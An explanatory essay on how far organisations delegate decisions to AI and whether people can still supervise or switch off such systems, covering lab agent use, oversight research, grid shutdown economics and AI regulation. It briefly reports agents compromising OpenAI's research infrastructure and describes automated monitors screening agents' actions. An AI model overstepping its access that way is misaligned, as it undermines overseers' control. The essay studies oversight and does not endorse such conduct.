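AI companies have good reason to delegate early, since they build the agents and employ people who know how to use them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the estimate uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

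Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task under supervision, so the figure does not mean that Claude decided a quarter of Anthropic's research. It led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and it worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. Anthropic drew the estimate from its internal records, with ratings from its own models.

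The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research from August to October. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI was speeding up progress mainly by helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Outsiders can check only some of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

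At this scale, machines also do most of the supervision. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and an automated monitor checked their actions before they ran. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Another system examines activity afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sending about 50 cases to people. On Mint's figures, people review about one case for every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and machines choose which ones they see.

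OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar division of labour. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday in the company's research organisation. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

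### People who let a chatbot decide

Outside work, some people delegate personal decisions to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which a chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. In one group of cases, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the chatbot wrote messages for them to send and told them how many hours to wait.

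The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of theirs. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" rating of the same conversation as agreement.

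Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Evidence that distortion had actually happened was rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The last two figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe risk reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development.

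Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. The ratings matter for the drift argument because people who enjoy handing over a decision are unlikely to demand it back.

The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out some losses that would matter to an organisation. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation doesn't count, because she can still act on her values. By the same reasoning, an accountant who could no longer do the books without software wouldn't count either, as long as the software worked.

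### How far this supports the drift argument

The evidence supports half of D1 well, the premise that people let machines make more decisions because machine decisions bring better results. Delegation is growing, quickly at the AI companies and less evenly elsewhere. The reason is less clear. Better results may explain why Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent succeeded more. But 55% of EY's respondents named agents' reliability or judgement among their three biggest obstacles, while 87% of Vanson Bourne's said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. Companies that delegate despite such doubts fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition better than FC's.

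The data provide much less evidence about D2, the claim that the decisions become too complex for people to make. When half of IT and security leaders cannot audit every action, the cause may be poor record-keeping, which a company can fix. EY's results are weak evidence that delegation and control can grow together. The 6% of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54% to 33%), though EY warns that this is a correlation.

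D3, that people depend on the machines too much to switch them off, is harder to establish. In EY's survey, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access at once. About a third did not say so, which is worrying, but even an organisation that can stop an agent may be unable to do its work afterwards. Tata's study comes closest to measuring whether organisations could do that work. Only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan for keeping operations going if they changed AI provider, and even that plan would replace one machine with another.

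These figures also cannot show whether delegation is irreversible. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that figure covers single actions. A company can revoke an agent's permission to send emails even though it cannot unsend the last one. A company could also undo any change its agents made to its software and still have nobody left who could maintain it. Researchers would have to follow the same organisations for years to see whether those organisations could take the work back.

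At least one organisation has recently taken back some authority. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. When OpenAI placed further limits on its Astra model in August, Astra's use of computing power for that kind of work fell by 59% in a week, but researchers gave most of the freed capacity to other models. OpenAI could accept the pause because it mainly delayed research. A similar pause at a bank or grid operator would have left customers waiting, and none of the surveys covered how long such an organisation could run without its agents.

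## Can people supervise machines that work faster than they do?

OpenAI's staff could shut down their training service because they had discovered what the agents were doing. If nobody can spot a machine's wrong decisions in time to change them, people control it in name only. To prevent this, most lawmakers and companies rely on human oversight, in which a person monitors the machine's decisions and has the power to correct or stop them. The machine's speed makes this difficult, but experiments suggest that people can be unreliable supervisors even when they have plenty of time.

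### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a welfare agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them wrong. If a reviewer needs two minutes per decision, checking them all takes about 333 hours, which is a day's work for about 42 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks.

The agency could check a random 5% instead. Two reviewers can get through almost all of those 500 decisions in a day, but on average they will see only five of the 100 errors. They may also see them too late. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people who review samples look at decisions that have already taken effect. A random sample is still a good way to measure the error rate. If the rate doubled, the reviewers would notice, because they would see about 50 errors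 in a five-day week instead of 25.

Reviewers see far more errors if they check the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software flags the 500 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. The same two people would then see 60 errors a day.

Targeting fails when the errors are in decisions the software doesn't flag. Say the software misreads one kind of foreign payslip but gives its readings high confidence scores, so it flags none of those cases. If 98 of the 100 errors come from those payslips, reviewers who check only the flagged decisions see just two errors a day, fewer than a random sample would have shown them. Their manager may conclude from the low count that the software is working well.

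| What people review | Reviewers needed | Errors seen if the flags work | Errors seen if the flags miss the payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| A random 5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The flagged 5% | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| 4% flagged, 1% random | 2 | about 49 | about 3 |

Splitting the work means the agency misses about 11 more errors a day when the flags are good. When they are bad, reviewers find roughly one payslip error a day among the 100 random picks, so they would probably notice the pattern within a week or two.

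All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see and leave correct decisions alone. The second assumption matters as much as the first. If 42 reviewers caught all 100 errors but wrongly overturned 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they would create 99 new errors, leaving the agency with almost as many errors as before.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking hard enough for evidence against it. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

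*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them.

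The average combines two kinds of mistake. Each person got one question that the chatbot had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people, about 38%, still answered it correctly. The overall score implies that people gave wrong answers to roughly 18% of the questions the chatbot had got right. At those rates, the welfare agency's reviewers would catch 38 errors a day and create almost 1,800. Trained staff handling routine claims should do much better than people answering questions about an unfamiliar language, Lojban. But even if they changed only a tenth as many correct decisions to wrong ones, they would still create more errors than they removed.

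In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list scored 73%, the group without it 74%, and the AI 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what you already believe. Someone who confirms one true claim in a wrong answer may then trust the rest. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

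Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others did very badly, and ten people are too few to support firm conclusions.

Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. In the first, many people who caught the chatbot's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues expect this to work less well on more consistent models. Better models also make fewer errors, so it is hard to predict whether supervisors would get better or worse results with them.

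People can also trust a machine too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently ignored, or failed to obtain, much of the useful information GPT-4 could have provided.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 earlier experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually beat either one alone. When the AI was better, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. FC assumes in premise A1 that machines are better at everything, which is the least favourable case for supervision.

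The best results come from narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The trial is good evidence that people with AI can do better than people without it. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial didn't measure how much the radiologists' supervision added.

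### Losing attention and skill

A reviewer at the welfare agency who checks 240 decisions a day encounters two or three errors. If the software's error rate falls to 0.1%, she encounters one about every four days. EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so improving the software can make its reviewer less reliable. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the related irony that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine.

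In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators blamed her distraction but also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure she was watching the road.

Experiments suggest that the design of the machine affects how closely people check it. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola describes some of his own research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). People relied more on an AI over time if it gave them direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. When it later gave them wrong guidance, they missed even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

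One remedy is to plant errors. Software for security screeners inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells the screener whether she caught them. The welfare agency could similarly slip ten wrong decisions into a reviewer's daily pile. If she caught six, the agency could estimate that she was missing about 40% of the real errors too, provided the planted ones were equally hard to spot.

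Loss of skill, or deskilling, is slower and harder to detect. The best-known evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in August 2025. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced AI and some after the doctors had been using it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of about a fifth. Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The team stressed the limits of an observational study in the media release on Scimex.

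A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations.

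The two studies counted different growths, so they can be compared only roughly. The Norwegian margin of error for experienced doctors just excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one but allows a smaller fall. Deskilling after a period of AI use is still a plausible but unproven risk. Neither study covers a generation of doctors who have never worked without AI and so have no earlier skill to lose, which is the case that matters most for the drift argument.

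### Laws that require a supervisor

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan drew on existing research to criticise laws that require human oversight. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

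Green argues that people can't do the job these policies give them. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion gives officials more power, but they often use it badly. London police who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

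Green's second criticism is that a human supervisor makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence serves no purpose, and one that does needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

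Supervisors can also be blamed for a machine's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a bad facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detectives had not chosen to buy it.

Some of Green's evidence suggests that human supervision can work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of the algorithm that scored their cases. This is a reason to test supervisors instead of assuming that they will fail or succeed, and Green proposes something similar.

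Green calls his alternative institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software was. If people were to supervise the algorithm, the agency would need experimental evidence that they could. None of the policies Green surveyed required such tests. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

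The proposal suits the difference in speed between people and machines, because a council can spend two months debating software that makes each decision in a fraction of a second. The proposal also puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. But the software may change after the vote. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, which helps with this problem. Monitoring does less to help councillors withdraw their approval. They may find that hard once the city depends on the software, so the council has the most power before the city adopts it.

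### What would make supervision work

EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Supervisors need a technical means to intervene, enough information to judge the machine's decisions, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS adds practical requirements, including time and training.

People need time, training and their managers' support to use their authority over a machine. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override the software, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Staff were meant to check the debt notices, but their targets rewarded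 volume, and many let notices through without a proper review.

Having little time affects both how much people check and how they check it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases. This is the same kind of targeted review as in the welfare example, and it has the same blind spot.

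More information can make supervision worse. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians used software to help choose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Confidence scores may be more useful, but only if the machine reports low confidence when it is wrong, which the payslip software did not.

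Training helps somewhat, especially if it lets people experience the machine's failures. But Green cites research in which automation bias survived training, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. A simpler measure is to have supervisors record their own answer before they see the machine's. Green and EDPS both consider this promising, though it means doing part of the job twice, which reduces the time the machine saves.

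In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide supervision among several people. In the welfare example, a caseworker would correct a single payment, a developer would look for patterns over several weeks and retrain the software, and a compliance officer would make sure the agency followed the law. They tried a planning template based on this idea in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. Using it in the hiring case showed that responsibility could be left with neither of two official overseers. They did not test whether supervisors who follow the template catch more errors.

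For systems of many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible and suggest setting limits on the agents before deployment. They thereby concede a good deal to the drift argument, because most decisions would take effect before anyone had looked at them. But people can change a machine without keeping up with it. The welfare agency keeps some real control if someone can recognise a misread payslip a week later and get the software fixed. It would lose that control if nobody could tell a right decision from a wrong one even in hindsight, as FC's D2 would require.

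Even after someone finds the payslip fault, a manager might leave the software running during the repair if nobody could process claims by hand, because 100 wrong decisions a day would do less harm than stopping all payments.

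## Could a society still switch off the machines that run its infrastructure?

The manager who leaves the payslip software running faces a small version of the problem in FC's premise D3, that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Whoever decides whether to stop the software behind a power grid or a payment network must also weigh the danger of letting it run against the harm of doing without it, but far more is at stake. The harm of doing without it depends heavily on what people have prepared in advance.

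### A switch, the authority to use it and a fallback

A switch is a technical means of disconnecting a machine from what it controls. Authority is the recognised right to use the switch, and who should have that right is a separate political question. A fallback is a way of running the service without the machine, by hand or with older, simpler automation.

To switch off a system safely, an organisation needs a switch it can reach, the authority to use it, and a way to keep working without the system. It can have two of these and still be stuck. A night-shift engineer at a waterworks may have the switch and know how to run the pumps by hand, but need the signature of a director who is asleep. A bank may have trained staff and a board willing to act, but the only switch may be held by the company that rents it the software. A minister with nominal control of a payment network may have the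 authority to shut it down but no other way to process payments.

The largest cost of switching off a machine that runs infrastructure is usually the cost of moving to a fallback. Suppose software runs a country's power grid, and an outage costs $10 billion a day. If engineers need 20 days to get the grid working under manual control, switching off the software costs $200 billion. They then find evidence of a 1% chance that the software will do $5 trillion of damage if it keeps running. The expected damage is $50 billion, which is less than the cost of switching it off, so a rational operator leaves it on. If manual control takes only two days to set up, switching off the software costs $20 billion, and the operator should do it.

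Switching the machines off generally makes sense when the probability of the damage times its size is greater than the daily cost of an outage times its length in days. If the damage would be $5 trillion, the probability must be higher than the total cost of the outage divided by $5 trillion.

| Time needed for the fallback | Cost of switching off | Smallest danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
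| 20 days | $200 billion | 4% |
| 5 days | $50 billion | 1% |
| 2 days | $20 billion | 0.4% |
| 2 days for services worth 90% of the total, 20 days for the rest | $38 billion | about 0.8% |

The software is equally dangerous in every row, so D3 depends on preparation and can be true of one country and false of its neighbour. Even in the first row, switching off the machines falls short of suicide, since an operator who saw a 10% chance of the same damage would accept a $200 billion loss to avoid an expected loss of $500 billion. The dollar figures leave out deaths, which would probably rise faster than the number of days because hospitals store limited fuel for their generators. A quick fallback is therefore more valuable than the table suggests.

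As the last row shows, a country on a limited budget could get most of the benefit of a full fallback if it could restore hospitals, water and food shops in two days and let everything else wait.

Even with a good fallback, officials would find a decision to switch off the machines hard to defend afterwards. If operators switched them off 100 times, each time at a 1% risk of disaster, they would expect 99 false alarms. The 100 shutdowns would cost $2 trillion and prevent one $5 trillion disaster on average, so they would be worthwhile overall, but an official who ordered one of the 99 would have no prevented disaster to justify the cost. The example also assumes that the switch works and that somebody has time to use it.

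### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. An expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe on the European system in over 20 years. The panel does not blame AI. Much of the automation involved was simple protective equipment that disconnects a generator when the voltage gets too high.

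Many generators also hold the voltage down while they run, by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnects to protect itself, the voltage can rise for the others, and they may disconnect too. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 megawatts across five provinces. These losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts, or roughly 8% of the Spanish demand that Digital Substation, a trade publication, gives for that moment. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21. According to the first chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), the whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the generators around Granada disconnected.

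Both countries had an automatic last defence that cuts off some customers when there is too little power to meet demand. It activated, but it could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but operators connected and disconnected them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and ENTSO-E found that operators had no time to connect the rest.

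Human control was too slow in this case, and more automation might have helped. No rule requiring a person's approval could have worked in those seconds. But people had made the important decisions much earlier, when they chose the voltages at which generators would disconnect. Many of these settings did not meet the rules or suit the grid's needs, and Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the requirements. Anyone with the right access could have checked the settings on any day of the previous year.

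A manual switch is therefore useful mainly against dangers that take hours or longer to develop, like the compromised research systems that OpenAI shut down in July 2026. Against a fast cascade, people have to rely on automatic protection they have set up and tested beforehand.

Recovery took about 2,000 times as long as the collapse. Operators had restored a line from France by 12:44 and one from Morocco by 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants then carried out a black start, which means starting without power from the grid. The two Portuguese plants that could do this failed on their first attempts and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. ENTSO-E reports that the transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 in Portugal and about 04:00 in Spain.

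Sixteen hours is one of the better results in the table, but it doesn't measure the time a country needs to manage without its machines. The operators were restarting their usual system, including its automation, and neighbouring grids were still running. If several countries used the same AI system and switched it off together, none of them could supply the others with power for a restart.

Portugal's failed attempts also show why a fallback needs rehearsal. The panel wants mandatory black-start tests every three years, or whenever operators make significant changes to the relevant equipment. A rehearsal has to cover more than the power stations, because other services fail at the same time. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) lists trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phone connections and internet access among the things that stopped working. An engineer whose emergency plan starts with phoning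 a colleague across the country may be unable to call or travel.

### How Montana dropped its shutdown rule

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), proposed by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, was mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. As introduced, it would also have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, fully or partially, to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

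The same section required a fallback that would let the operator keep the facility running without the AI. Operators would have had to test their plans and review them every year, and to consider the possible disruption before a full shutdown. The bill gave no state official the power to order a shutdown, so the operator would have kept that authority and borne the whole cost.

Legislators had removed all of these duties by the time Montana Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025, and it does not mention a switch, a fallback or a test. The enacted version requires an operator to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised national or international framework. The operator can do this after it has put the AI to work, and a plan it has already prepared under federal rules is enough.

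Legislators also narrowed the range of AI systems that the section covers. The first version applied to any machine-learning system that controlled a critical facility, but the enacted one applies only if the system makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". As MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) points out, the act doesn't define that term further, though it lists many exceptions. The critical facilities fall into 22 categories, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks.

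A less obvious change could matter more in the long run. The act requires any state or local restriction on computing to be narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest", a test that governments usually find very hard to pass. The first version listed such interests, including making sure that people could shut down an AI system and take back control of critical infrastructure. The final version replaces that interest with making sure that the facility has a risk management policy. The list is only illustrative, so a court could still accept a shutdown rule, and a later legislature could amend the act. But a Montana town that wanted such a rule for its waterworks would find it harder to defend than under the original bill.

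Neither version of the bill includes legislators' reasons for these changes. Zolnikov told a reporter that other states were regulating AI because of "fear-mongering" and that this was unfair to business. He was talking about AI laws in general, so his remark is only a hint about the reasons, but it does fit the example of the careful firm and its faster rival.

### Advice from the security agencies

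Operators who want a fallback anyway can use the guidance in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine security agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The American agency CISA led the work with its Australian counterpart. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as the valves in a water treatment plant.

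The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so they suggest safety limits that force the system to stop and involve a person.

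Their advice on fallbacks is more specific than anything in Montana's first bill. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must get before they return to a system without it, and add the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their emergency procedures. Supplier contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and operators should ask whether the equipment can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. This deals with the bank's problem of having its switch in someone else's office.

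The agencies recommend reverting to "traditional automation or manual" operation. The Iberian blackout illustrates why they include traditional automation, since nobody can balance a modern grid entirely by hand. A realistic fallback for a grid is probably the control software it used before AI, along with people who still understand it. Keeping such people is difficult. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, which fits the mixed evidence on deskilling among doctors. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other sources, including thermometers, voltage readings and their own senses. They also value human involvement in everyday decisions, partly because it keeps staff in practice for an emergency.

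These recommendations are voluntary, as the agencies say, and are addressed to individual owners and operators. A waterworks that follows every recommendation could bring in 20 retired engineers if its AI failed. If the same AI failed at 50 waterworks on the same day, they might all call the same 20 people.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires a switch for some systems. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it while it runs. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

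This gives supervisors a switch and some ability to use it, but Article 14 does not require a fallback. A state that is safe for the machine can be an emergency for the people who depend on it. If the software at a pumping station stops every pump without damaging any of them, it has halted safely, but the town has no water. A separate EU directive deals with the resilience of critical organisations, but the stop button by itself leaves the operator in the top row of the table.

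Much of the AI in infrastructure may not be legally required to have even a stop button. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm and are used by an organisation that a member state has officially identified as critical. AI that only makes the infrastructure cheaper or more efficient to run wouldn't count.

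The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guide include software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, which is classed as high-risk, and software that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid every 15 minutes, which is not. The Commission accepts that a fault in the forecasting software could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but reasons that the link between the software and any harm is indirect.

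That is a sensible way to decide which machines might injure someone, but it doesn't reliably identify the ones people cannot do without. Software that chose which power stations ran could fall outside the rules if separate equipment protected the wires. After relying on that software for ten years, the operator might be unable to run the grid without it, even though Article 14 had never applied to it.

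The draft does give operators one reason to keep a backup. Under the draft, operators assessing whether an AI system is a safety component should consider whether another system could prevent the same physical harm. A company with an independent backup might therefore avoid the high-risk rules. But the backup only has to prevent that harm, not keep the service running.

These rules will not apply to infrastructure until 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only purposes such as automation or service efficiency.

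According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply, so the exemption gives companies a reason to automate before the deadline.

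### Who pays for a fallback?

A fallback costs money every year, in staff, training and spare equipment, and most years nobody uses it. In the grid example, suppose a 1% warning comes once a decade. Without a fast fallback, the operator leaves the software on and accepts an expected loss of $50 billion. With one, the operator switches the software off and loses $20 billion. The fallback saves $30 billion a decade, or $3 billion a year.

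The fallback also helps when the software breaks. If that happens once in 50 years, cutting the outage from 20 days to two saves $180 billion, or another $3.6 billion a year on average. So the country should be willing to pay up to $6.6 billion a year for it. If it costs $3 billion and there are 30 million households, that comes to $100 per household.

The company running the grid would benefit much less. Suppose it must compensate customers for a tenth of their losses from any outage, and the most it can lose in a disaster is its own value of $100 billion. The fallback would save it $18 billion when the software breaks, which averages $360 million a year. After a warning of a 1% chance of disaster, the company's expected loss from the disaster would be $1 billion, while a two-day shutdown would cost it $2 billion in compensation, so it would leave the software on even with an excellent fallback.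 It would not spend $3 billion a year on a fallback, and if a law required it to, it would still have no financial reason to use the switch.

The Iberian investigation found a gap of this kind. Some of Spain's conventional power stations did not help control the voltage as the rules required, and ENTSO-E notes that they faced no economic consequence. The panel does not say that this was why they fell short, but a regulator that sets no penalty for missing a safety duty shouldn't be surprised when some companies neglect it.

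Montana's first bill would have made the operator pay for everything. That can work for a grid company with no competitors, as long as somebody checks that the fallback exists, because a regulator can let the company recover the cost through customers' bills. Payment firms and cloud providers have competitors, so one that paid for a fallback would be in the same position as the careful firm unless a rule made the others pay too.

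It makes more sense for taxpayers to fund preparations that no single company can make. If dozens of companies rely on the same AI supplier, each can practise losing its own connection, but only a joint exercise would show whether they could all cope on the same day. An exercise that covered a twentieth of the economy and went completely wrong for a day would cost about $500 million at the outage rate in the example. Companies would have little reason to risk that unless a government shared the cost.

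## What would be gained and lost if machines made all the decisions?

Paying for fallbacks and rehearsals makes sense only if people ought to be able to take decisions back from machines. FC assumed this, and most laws that require human oversight rest on the same assumption. But if machines made better decisions than people and did not exploit them, human control would mean more deaths and higher costs every year, and its defenders would have to explain what people gained in return.

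### The case for letting machines decide

Some of the best evidence that machines can make better decisions than people comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in the journal Science. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They start with a patient's complaint, ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system got 83.2% of 304 very hard cases right, while physicians with reference materials got 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system got 80.3% right and the physicians 46.8%.

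If the emergency figures held in a real hospital, letting the machine diagnose 1,000 such patients would produce about 335 more correct diagnoses. Requiring a doctor to approve each diagnosis might reduce that gain, because people working with a more accurate AI usually do worse than the AI alone.

The comparison makes the machine look somewhat better than it is. Specialists and medical teams normally handle the hardest cases, but UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the study tested only general physicians working alone. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the consultations were written simulations, in which software could invent an answer if the patient's file lacked one. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so the diagnoses in the unreviewed cases may contain mistakes too. Nobody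 measured whether patients got better. Microsoft plans to test real-world use with a Boston hospital.

A machine that could diagnose illness perfectly would not necessarily govern well, because a diagnosis has a right answer that someone can check later, and some government decisions don't. Suppose a government can afford either a hospital wing that would save 40 lives or a flood barrier that would protect 3,000 homes. A machine might predict both numbers better than any minister, but the predictions don't determine how many homes are worth a life. Somebody has to decide that, or the machine has to work out what people would want.

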